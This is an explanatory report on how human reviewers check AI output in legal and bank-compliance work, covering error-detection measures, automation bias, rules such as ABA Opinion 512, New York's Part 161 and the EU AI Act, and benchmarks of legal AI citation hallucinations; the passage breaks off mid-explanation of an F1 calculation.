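# Human review of AI-assisted legal and compliance work: how well it catches errors and what organisations learn from it

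## What is human review of AI-assisted legal and compliance work, and how is its quality measured?

Lawyers, courts and banks use AI systems to draft documents, read case files and sort warnings about suspicious payments. These systems make mistakes, so a person usually checks the output before anyone acts on it. When this check is compulsory, it is called human-in-the-loop review, and nothing goes to the court, client or regulator until a person has looked at it. Many of the newer tools run on large language models, which are programs that generate text from patterns in their training data. These models sometimes produce made-up material stated as fact, which researchers call hallucination. The standard legal example is a citation to a court case that does not exist.

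An escaped error is one that passes review and reaches a court, client, regulator or customer. The number of escaped errors depends on the reviewer as well as the software.

### Three typical tasks

Professional rules require a lawyer who uses AI to draft a brief, the written argument that a party files with a court, to check it before signing. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York court system's rules on AI, describes this as a problem of allocating effort, in which the lawyer must decide what to check, what to keep and what to redo. Checking that a cited case exists is quick, but it takes longer to work out whether a quotation is faithful, whether the argument overstates what a case decided, or whether the analysis is sound. The lawyer also has no figures on where the particular tool tends to make mistakes in this kind of document.

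A court attorney's task can be more structured. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt collection cases (rulings for the plaintiff when the defendant never responds). *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a file averages about 55 pages, and that the court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each one, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an assistant that marks each requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", gives a short explanation and links to the passages it relied on. For example, if the creditor must state the date of the last payment, the reviewer sees the sentence with the date and can open the page it came from. The attorney and the judge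 still make the decision. So far the researchers have tested the assistant with 66 law students, and not on live cases.

In the third task, a compliance analyst at a bank reviews alerts about payments. Monitoring software compares payments with a set of rules, or with a customer's usual behaviour, and raises an alert when something looks odd. Most alerts turn out to be false alarms. Under a manual for US bank examiners, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the analyst should research the customer, document a conclusion and pass it to a person or committee with authority to decide whether the bank files a suspicious activity report with the government. (FFIEC is the council through which US bank regulators agree examination standards, and the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering.)

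*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes an AI system that recommends whether the analyst should dismiss an alert, keep monitoring or escalate. It also gives reasons, cited evidence, a list of missing evidence and suggested next steps. The system was tested only on synthetic data, so the paper illustrates what an analyst would see but not how well analysts perform. If the analyst wrongly agrees to dismiss an alert, there is no opposing lawyer to object, just as there is none in a default judgment, where the defendant is absent.

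### Approving, sampling and monitoring

In each of these tasks a person approves every output. Organisations can also review a sample of the outputs, usually afterwards, and draw conclusions about the rest. Or they can have a person monitor the system as it runs, with the power to stop or correct it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the usual terms for human oversight. A human is "in the loop" when they approve each decision, "on the loop" when they monitor and step in, and "over the loop" when they set objectives and review aggregate performance. Sampling can fit more than one of these terms. It can be a form of aggregate review, which is over the loop, but *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) classes periodic after-the-fact review as a delayed kind of on-the-loop work.

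What happens if the reviewer does nothing matters more than the label given to the review. The process stops if approval is compulsory, whereas under monitoring the output goes ahead. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) bases its classification on this difference and concludes that somebody who approves every decision without exercising judgement is a necessary part of the process but is not overseeing it. A monitor who looks at fewer decisions, but understands them and can intervene, may offer better protection.

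Approval gives the reviewer a chance to stop every error, but review time grows with the number of outputs. Sampling takes less time and can yield an estimate of the overall error rate, but errors outside the sample may already have done damage by the time anyone finds a problem. Monitoring works only if some signal separates bad outputs from merely unusual ones.

Organisations can combine these forms of review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layering them according to the stakes, with individual approval for cases that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time correction of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system or how people use it. A bank could have analysts approve each dismissal, a second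 team reinvestigate some of them every month, and a manager watch for a sudden jump in the dismissal rate.

### What checking the text can and cannot find

An error of commission, such as an invented case, a misquoted source or a wrong date, is visible in the output, so the reviewer can check it against the record. An error of omission leaves out something that should be there, such as a controlling precedent (an earlier decision that binds the court) or a fact that changes the outcome. As Williams puts it, "Nothing in the output points to what is absent." For example, a brief can cite ten real cases and quote them all correctly but still omit the one that decides the matter.

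Williams goes further and argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. This somewhat overstates the work needed in practice. An experienced lawyer may notice that a famous case is missing, and a second, independent search takes less work than writing the brief again. But in both situations the lawyer is comparing the draft with something outside it, because even a careful reading of the draft alone would not be enough to find the omission.

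The problem is more manageable when the material is finite. If the Los Angeles assistant reports that nothing in a file supports the alleged debt, the attorney can check by reading the file, but this takes time. When Worledge and colleagues had trained research assistants apply the full set of requirements by hand, a case took them 14.1 minutes on average, more than three times as long as the court's own attorneys have. Links to the source passages make it faster to check what the assistant found, but do little to reveal a passage it overlooked. An analyst reviewing an alert faces the same difficulty, because every transaction in the AI's summary may be accurate while the money moved through an account the summary omits. A list of missing evidence, like the one in the system Torres and colleagues designed, helps only with the gaps the model flags.

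### Two rates, and why one number is not enough

Good review does not mean rejecting as much as possible. The aim is what researchers call appropriate reliance: accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Williams reduces this to two rates that a researcher can measure for a given tool and task:

- how often the reviewer accepts correct output;
- how often the reviewer catches wrong output, which is the detection rate.

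Either rate is easy to maximise at the expense of the other. A reviewer who accepts everything scores 100% on the first rate and zero on the second.

Figures that combine the tool's performance with the reviewer's hide how many errors the reviewer caught. Suppose a tool produces 100 citations, five of them wrong, and the reviewer approves them all. The final list is 95% accurate, but the reviewer has caught nothing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that 16 reported the accuracy of the final decision, which cannot by itself distinguish good judgement from simple compliance. The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject, has the same weakness, because a low rate may mean that the tool is good or that the reviewer is lenient.

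Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough independent checking. Worledge and colleagues consider over-reliance most damaging when people accept a wrong recommendation on a question they would have answered correctly alone.

To detect that, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without the AI. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis examined, participants gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. Worledge and colleagues used a separate group of students who worked without the assistant. A law firm checking AI drafts usually has neither a recorded first opinion nor a comparison group, so it can count how often its lawyers changed the draft but not how often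 the draft caused them to make a mistake they would otherwise have avoided.

This report also uses two measures from research on search engines. Recall is the share of the items sought that a search or check finds. Precision is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly. The two can differ widely, as they did in the Los Angeles experiment. Of the 204 case reviews that students did without AI, 32 involved a file with a defect in the date of last payment or the time limit for suing. The students rejected 91% of the defective files on that requirement (recall), but only 41% of their rejections were justified (precision), so most were false alarms. For students with the AI assistant, recall was 97% and precision was 57%.

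Those defects were flaws in the creditors' paperwork, not mistakes by the AI. Recall equals the detection rate only when reviewers are looking for the AI's own errors. A reviewer with a good assistant could find more bad filings than before and still accept most of the assistant's mistakes.

Measuring recall also requires someone to establish how many errors there were, including those the reviewer missed. Worledge and colleagues did this by having three research assistants label each case independently and taking the majority answer. This is feasible for a closed file and a fixed list of requirements, but much harder for a brief, because lawyers may disagree about what a complete one would contain.

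### Counting the errors that escape

The tool's error rate and the reviewer's detection rate combine in a simple formula:

escaped errors = number of outputs × tool error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The last term is the share of errors that the reviewer misses. The table applies the formula to some invented figures.

| Citations | Share wrong | Share of errors caught | Errors that escape, on average |
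|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 60% | 2 |
| 100 | 1% | 30% | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1% | 0% | 1 |
| 300 | 1% | 30% | 2.1 |

In the first row, the tool gets five citations wrong, the reviewer catches three and two reach the court. In the second row, the tool is five times better and the reviewer half as good, and the average number of wrong citations reaching the court falls to 0.7. With an error rate of 1%, even a reviewer who catches nothing lets through fewer false citations than the more careful reviewer in the first row. Better tools can therefore reduce total harm even while reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors, so a falling detection rate does not prove that things are getting worse. The gain can disappear if AI makes drafting so easy that the office files three times as many citations. In the last row, this brings the average back to about two.

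The formula leaves out severity, so a wrong page number and an invented precedent each count as one error. Williams uses a method from engineering that assesses a failure by how often it happens, how severe it is and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. A serious calculation would treat each type of error separately and weight the results by severity.

Separating the types of error also guards against misreading a fall in the average detection rate. If a new version of a tool stops inventing cases but still misdescribes real ones, the average will fall even if reviewers are just as careful, because invented cases are comparatively easy to catch. The formula also leaves out the harm of rejecting correct work, which may be considerable where false alarms are common.

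Few organisations could currently supply these numbers. According to Williams, existing studies measure the failure rates of particular legal tools at a single point in time, but not how easy the failures are to detect.

### Proof that a review happened, and proof that it worked

Organisations have plenty of records showing that review took place, such as signatures, completed checklists, approval logs and written reasons. These records show who was responsible for the review, but not how many errors that person caught. Williams gives the example of *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in a federal court in Mississippi, in which a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the lawyer's firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output.

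Bank supervisors also focus on process, because whether to report a customer is a matter of judgement. FFIEC instructs examiners to concentrate on whether the bank has an effective process for making these decisions, and lets them review individual decisions to test that process. An analyst's note explaining why an alert was harmless is useful evidence of the analyst's reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the customer was honest.

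Gaube and colleagues set a harder standard, judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. To meet their standard, somebody has to compare the reviewers' decisions with answers reached independently.

Worledge and colleagues made such a comparison for human review before any AI was involved. They rechecked the files of 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have had to correct first.

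## What do the rules ask of reviewers?

The rules on AI-assisted legal work require a person to check the output and take responsibility for it, but they do not set a minimum share of errors that the person must catch. They differ on how much checking is enough and on whether the lawyer, the court or the software company must ensure that the checking is effective.

### Opinion 512: less checking for a familiar tool

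The main national guidance on AI for American lawyers is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary organisation of lawyers, issued in July 2024. It is advisory, because each state sets and enforces its own rules of professional conduct. As Williams summarises it, a lawyer who uses AI should have a reasonable understanding of the tool's "capabilities and limitations", if necessary by consulting someone who knows more about it, and should verify the output. How much verification is appropriate depends on the tool and the task.

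The opinion lets a lawyer check less in some circumstances. National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026), a critical article, quotes the key passage. A tool designed for legal practice, or for a limited task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's "prior experience" provides "a reasonable basis for relying on its results". In the opinion's example, a lawyer who wants AI summaries of many long contracts may not need to review the whole set by hand after testing the tool on a smaller set and finding the summaries accurate. The Mississippi Bar copied the passage on prior experience word for word into its own ethics opinion.

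The National Law Review article argues that this advice is wrong. Vendors change their tools constantly, so a lawyer's experience with a tool last week may be a poor guide to how it behaves today. Opinion 512 itself calls AI "a rapidly moving target". The article would accept a test on a subset as support for a first pass through the documents if the test is recent and uses the same tool, workflow and document set.

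Experience is also weak evidence because lawyers remember only the errors they noticed. A lawyer who has never caught a tool inventing a case may have a reliable tool or may often miss invented cases, and the lawyer cannot tell which from experience alone.

A deliberate test avoids this problem if the lawyer compares each tested summary with its contract, but a small test proves little. Suppose a lawyer checks 20 randomly chosen summaries and finds no mistakes. A tool that got 14% of its summaries wrong would still pass this test about one time in 20, so the lawyer cannot confidently rule out an error rate that high. If 500 contracts remain, about 70 of their summaries could be faulty. To rule out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence, the lawyer would need to check about 300 summaries and find no errors.

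### New York: what binds everyone, and what a judge may add

New York's court rule on AI, 22 NYCRR Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026. The Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) created the rule and contains a statewide policy and, in an appendix, a model rule. The policy covers civil and criminal cases in all the system's courts. Lawyers and parties may use AI to prepare court papers if they meet the duties that already apply to anyone who submits a paper. They should not have to disclose using AI, since those duties are the same whether or not they use it.

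The detailed duty to review is in the model rule, which applies only where a judge adopts it. Judges may decide whether to have a rule on AI, and the order encourages those who want one to use the model. Under the model rule, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. By signing, they certify that they did the review and that the paper contains no such material. If the judge finds otherwise, sanctions may follow.

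Williams explains that judges may choose whether to adopt the model rule, so it is not a statewide duty, but it is easy to mistake for one. *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (2026), the court system's announcement to lawyers, quotes the review requirement as one the new rule places on attorneys who use AI. Williams also describes the rule's duties in places as if they were general.

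Older rules on signatures applied to everyone in the New York courts. Under those rules, as the model rule describes them, a person who signs and submits a paper certifies that it contains no false material statement of fact and no frivolous legal argument. Lawyers must also follow their rules of professional conduct. A lawyer who files an invented case is therefore at risk even if the judge has not adopted the model rule.

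The model rule mainly targets fabrication, which is one kind of error of commission. A brief that omits the controlling precedent would satisfy the rule's wording, although the lawyer might still have breached the general duty of competence. But the paper must contain no fabrications, however carefully the lawyer checked for them.

### The EU AI Act: oversight by design, for a limited set of tools

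Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor how it operates and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

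These requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some uses in the courts. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

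The same regulation softened a duty on organisations, including law firms, that use any AI system. The original Act required them to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. According to the new regulation's recitals, they now have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge.

AI tools that lawyers use to prepare a client's case are not high-risk under the justice section of Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that this section covers AI intended for judicial authorities or people acting on their behalf, and a party's lawyer is neither. A court-appointed expert may count as acting on the court's behalf, but one appointed by a party does not. A law firm can still come under the high-risk rules through other uses of AI, such as selecting job applicants.

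Tools for judges and court staff can fall on either side of the line, depending on what they do.

| What the tool does | Position in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment, or a decision in a small claim | High-risk |
| Analyses the facts of a case, picks precedents and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Searches case law by keyword or area of law | Not high-risk |
| Builds a timeline from the evidence without evaluating it | Not high-risk |
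| Transcribes hearings | Not high-risk |
| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists facts the draft does not address | Exempt, because it only improves work a person has completed |

On this reading, a European version of the Los Angeles assistant for default judgments would probably be high-risk, because it assesses whether each legal requirement is satisfied. A provider could not avoid this classification by requiring human approval. According to the European Commission, human involvement does not change a system's purpose and matters only as evidence that the tool's task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. The guidelines are a draft, so the final version may change some of these distinctions. Salgado Areias and de Sousa Costa report in *Classification of high risk AI systems* that the Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July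 2026.

### Can an organisation prove that its reviewers resist automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14, which names automation bias, is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Its wording is weak, however, because it requires providers to enable people to "remain aware" of the bias but does not directly require anyone to reduce it. A provider might conclude that a warning in the user manual is enough.

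Laux and Ruschemeier reject that interpretation. They argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, the measures must make over-reliance less likely in practice. They also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and the working environment, which can all affect automation bias. They think Article 26 could plausibly be read as placing a similar duty on deployers, although it does not mention automation bias. Both points are legal arguments that a court could reject.

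An organisation could fairly easily document its side of the arrangement with training records, job descriptions, the provider's instructions and logs of who approved what. Proving that reviewers were resisting automation bias would be much harder, because awareness is a state of mind and a single wrong approval does not show why the reviewer made it. Testing the oversight arrangement experimentally would give better evidence, but repeating a past process for a lawsuit would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and the time recorded for each decision. An expert could cite a 20-second approval of a 55-page file as evidence, though a reviewer who took four minutes might have missed just as much.

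They also argue that showing bias requires knowing the right answer, and that judicial decisions have no standard of correctness outside the legal process. This is an obstacle when the dispute is about how a judge should have weighed the evidence. It matters less for many of the errors that reviewers of AI output need to catch, because anyone can check whether a case exists or whether a file contains the date of the last payment. An organisation could measure how often its reviewers catch those errors and offer the results as partial evidence that its oversight works.

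Article 14 could also lead reviewers to reject too much AI output. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, so providers may design their systems to encourage rejection. Reviewers would then catch more errors but also reject more correct output, and the deployer and the people affected would bear the consequences.

The exemptions leave another gap, because Article 14 does not apply to a tool that is exempt from the high-risk category, and the provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. A judge who uses an exempt tool to look for facts missing from a finished draft could easily come to assume that the judgment is complete if the tool finds none, which would be automation bias.

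### Data protection: did a person really decide?

Data-protection law treats human review as a protection for the person affected by a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" when these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank's refusal of a loan is a typical example. The article matters little for a lawyer's brief, because a brief only argues for a decision.

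The hard part is deciding how much a person has to contribute before a decision stops being automated. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that a final decision still counts as automated if it was decisively based on the automated one, even if the person responsible had the power to decide differently. They conclude that an organisation could meet all the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

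A person's formal approval is therefore not enough to take a decision outside Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier describe the required level of involvement as unclear, and consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human made the decision. The override rate is too ambiguous to settle whether a human did.

The UK has put meaningful involvement into the statute itself. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful in particular cases, but it does not specify how many wrong outputs the person must catch.

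### Duties that depend on missing evidence

Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, argues that rules of this kind depend on knowledge that nobody has produced. Williams analyses the rules, policies, reports and training materials that guide lawyers, judges and court staff in New York, including Opinion 512 and Part 161, and restates their requirements in the terms of automation research. To understand a tool, lawyers need confidence in it that matches its real performance, and to check in proportion to the task, they need to know which tasks it does badly. Both require measured error rates for the particular tool and kind of work.

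The New York documents repeatedly call for evidence of how accurate AI tools are. Training materials tell lawyers to find out whether a tool has "a known error rate" and whether that rate is acceptable. A 2026 state bar report on access to justice advises legal aid organisations to include error rates in their measures of success, and experts from the National Center for State Courts recommend independent testing. The state bar's 2026 ethics guidelines tell lawyers to vet tools for "reliability, accuracy, and security", but acknowledge that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

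According to Williams, institutions fill this gap with procedures:

- **Written policies** instruct lawyers to verify output, without establishing how much verification a particular tool needs.
- **Private pilots** test a tool on whatever documents an office has to hand, and other offices never see the results.
- **Training** teaches lawyers that they must know a tool's limits, but cannot supply the missing measurements.
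- **Specialists** can advise on a tool, but have no settled body of evidence to draw on.

The court system's technology division can approve an AI tool as technologically safe, but approval does not mean that the tool is suitable for any particular task. The courts' interim policy does exclude one kind of tool, general-purpose AI, from legal writing and research because it may invent citations and analysis.

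Certification assigns responsibility but does not show that relying on the tool was appropriate. A lawyer who does not know the tool's error rates can check everything, use the tool only for parts of the job that are easy to verify, or check what is practical and accept the remaining risk. Checking everything may take up most of the time the tool saved. The burden is heaviest for legal aid offices and people without lawyers, who have the least capacity to test anything.

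This study examines documents, so it shows what New York's institutions demand and recommend, not how many errors the state's lawyers catch. Williams also recognises that some measurements exist, especially for the software that sorts documents in lawsuits, which has well-established evaluation methods. But lawyers lack evidence they can apply to the tool and task in front of them.

The argument is most convincing when applied to Opinion 512, because a lawyer cannot sensibly reduce checking in proportion to a risk that nobody has measured. It is weaker for invented citations, because a lawyer who looks up every case in a brief does not need to know how often the tool invents one. Williams also accepts that citation checking is a defined task with adequate software to support it.

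### What a duty on the signer can do

Courts have a good reply to Williams, which is that a duty to review is meant to settle who is responsible, not to measure anything. If lawyers could blame the software, clients and opponents would bear the consequences of errors they had no chance to prevent. The duty puts those consequences on the signer, who chose the tool and could have checked its output, and it still works when the vendor releases a new version.

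New York judges applied this principle before Part 161. Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* describes a case where a lawyer admitted using AI and said he had verified the results but must have missed some errors. The judge held that relying on the research of others, including AI, does not excuse false citations. The ruling did not depend on what share of the errors the lawyer had caught.

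Responsibility may also make people more careful. Laux and Ruschemeier list a user's accountability for the outcome among the factors that psychologists associate with automation bias. A lawyer who risks a public sanction will probably check more citations than one who does not. But neither Part 161 nor Opinion 512 provides data on how much more lawyers check or how many extra errors they find. Counting sanctions would not show this either, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI or how many errors they would have contained without the threat of sanctions.

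Deterrence also depends on someone discovering the error afterwards. An invented case is risky to file because the opposing lawyer can search for it and find nothing. A missing precedent is less likely to be noticed, especially if the other side has no lawyer or, as in a default judgment, never appears. The threat of sanctions is therefore probably weakest for the errors that are also hardest to find by reading a draft. Even lawyers who take the threat seriously need to know where the tool tends to fail, because they can't work out where to look from the duty alone.

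## What errors do legal AI tools make, and how many can software find?

Chatbots invent court cases less often than they did in 2023, but legal AI tools still cite real cases for claims those cases do not support and leave out law that matters. In tests, the better AI checkers find almost all invented cases. They find fewer of the subtler errors, and many do little better than chance at detecting that something is missing from a document.

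### Five ways to get a citation wrong

American lawyers cite cases in a standard form. In "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)", the decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of a series of law reports, and the passage the lawyer relies on is on page 767. Any of these parts can be wrong while the others are right. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the citation errors they found in court filings into five types:

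- Non-existent case: a plaintiff without a lawyer in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case.
- Mismatched name: a lawyer in Pennsylvania cited a case called *Tinch* with a database number that belongs to a different case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*.
- Wrong page reference: the case is real, but the cited page does not contain the passage. For example, the brief points to page 511 when the passage is on page 514.
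- Misquotation: a plaintiff in Colorado quoted the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO* on the power of courts to punish bad-faith conduct. The quotation does not appear in the decision.
- Misstated holding (a holding is the legal point a court decided): a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that people suing for defamation must show exactly what the defamatory content was and where it came from. The decision does not discuss this.

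A reviewer can find the first two errors by looking up the reference. They have to open the decision to find a wrong page or a misquotation, and read and understand it to find a misstated holding.

Misstated holdings are common. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public database that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations in October 2026. In 933 of them, somebody cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. Specialist tools make this mistake too. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender complains that the AI tools in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases, often cite cases that do not support the stated principle.

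Some errors fall outside these five types. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), which classifies the errors of legal AI agents, also includes omitting an exception to a rule and confusing the rank of legal sources. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited source must not only exist but also support the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date.

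A Thai case shows why the date of a statute's text matters. In 2014 a court refused to let a woman inherit her dead sister's social security payment because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) gave a model the facts and the current text of the statute, and it answered that the sister could inherit. The answer relied on the wrong version of the right section. Across 13 models, using the current text of amended law instead of the text in force at the time lowered scores by an average of 0.25 on a ten-point scale, and by 0.45 where the rule itself had changed. The paper's measure of whether models cited the right sections did not detect the problem.

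### How often do chatbots invent citations?

Liu and colleagues asked eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, which were based on real filings that contained AI hallucinations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the reference.

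By this measure, the GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for an early version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The rise is too large to be plausibly due to chance. If errors occur independently, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at the lowest rate, and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's rate.

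These rates leave out wrong pages, misquotations and misstated holdings, so the share of faulty citations must be higher. But the prompts came from filings that already contained errors, so they may be harder than average. Each of the eight models was at one time the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so the test is most relevant to people without lawyers and to lawyers who use a general chatbot. It doesn't measure how often OpenAI's newer GPT-6 models invent cases.

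The newer models in the test also created more work for reviewers, because they cited more cases per document and less famous ones. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had itself been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one of the GPT-4o models. A lawyer may remember what a landmark case decided, but an obscure case takes longer to check because the lawyer has to find it, which may not be possible in a free database, and then read it to see whether it supports the point. Citing less famous cases isn't simply a fault, though, since a more specific precedent can make a better argument.

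Models are bad at recalling precedents from memory. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) described legal problems from real court opinions to 21 models, mostly from 2025 or earlier, and asked which cases the court had cited. The models could not search, and none scored above 7 out of 100. A real and relevant case counted as wrong if the court had not cited it, so the scores do not show how often the models invented cases. Telling the models to admit uncertainty reduced confident wrong answers but did not help them find the right cases.

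### Do tools that search legal databases do better?

Legal research companies try to solve this problem with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a legal database, then passes the documents it finds to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. LexisNexis once advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that kind of claim with more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supported a statement. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated more often. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately.

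One exchange in the study's 2024 preprint shows how a linked citation can mislead. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named a real case decided by a different judge and gave its real reference, so a reviewer who clicked the link would have found a genuine decision.

The study's product coverage is out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study covers neither Lexis's Protégé nor West's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. Newer tests exist, but each covers only part of what lawyers do.

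*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the features in Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI that compare the law of all fifty states. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people start a business while they draw benefits. Westlaw AI answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI, through its Protégé tool, answered 64% correctly, compared with 50% for always answering yes.

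Westlaw AI found 91% of the provisions that existed, but only half of its positive answers were correct. Lexis+ AI found 29% of the provisions, and 69% of its positive answers were correct. A lawyer can check every state on a list from Lexis+ AI without learning that most of the relevant states are missing.

These scores may be too low. Westlaw AI accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background information they gave it. The answer key, which lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling, was also incomplete. STARA, a research tool that members of the team had helped to build, found self-employment programmes in five states that the government lawyers had missed. Correcting the key for such omissions raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers focused these corrections on STARA's apparent errors, so the commercial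 tools may also have been right more often than their scores suggest.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems on 317 questions about the GDPR and a national civil code, and broke the answers down into single factual claims. Each system combined one of two search methods with one of four language models. The best system, which used GPT-5, made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 20% of its answers on the GDPR and 8% on the civil code. The worst systems did so in nearly half of their answers.

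Only 1.5% of the best system's claims about the GDPR were faulty, but its answers averaged about 18 claims, so many answers contained a faulty one. These answers are hard to review because the error is usually a single claim among many correct ones.

Search helps most current models, but not all. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 33 models on 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions. With a search tool, 27 scored higher than without it and six scored lower. The top score was 7.78 out of 10 on the rubric that Thai bar examiners use, so even the best model lost marks on the verdict or the reasoning. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on deliberately difficult questions about legal cases, research, medicine and coding. The best one, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated about 30% of the time.

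The hallucination rates in these studies are hard to compare because the researchers counted different things. A model can cite only real law and still misread it, so it may rarely invent citations but often give wrong or unsupported answers.

High error rates in AI tools also do not prove that lawyers would do better alone. Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared ChatGPT and three legal research products with a group of lawyers on 200 questions about US law. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the AI tools were more accurate than the lawyers. But Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes that key companies did not take part and at least one major vendor took the test but kept its results private. The published scores may therefore overstate the accuracy of legal AI tools as a whole.

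### Can an AI agent check citations?

Checking a citation is a narrower job than writing a brief, so software that makes mistakes when drafting might still be able to check citations. To test this, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and inserted errors of the five types into half of them. They added 300 AI-written statements of what a case had decided, 258 of which were wrong. They ran AI agents on 390 of the resulting 1,300 excerpts. These agents were language models that worked in steps and could look up citations, search the web and read decisions before flagging anything.

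The agent that used GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% for GPT-5 without the tools. Its F1 score was only 55.0%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Anyone who knows F1 and recall can work out the precision:

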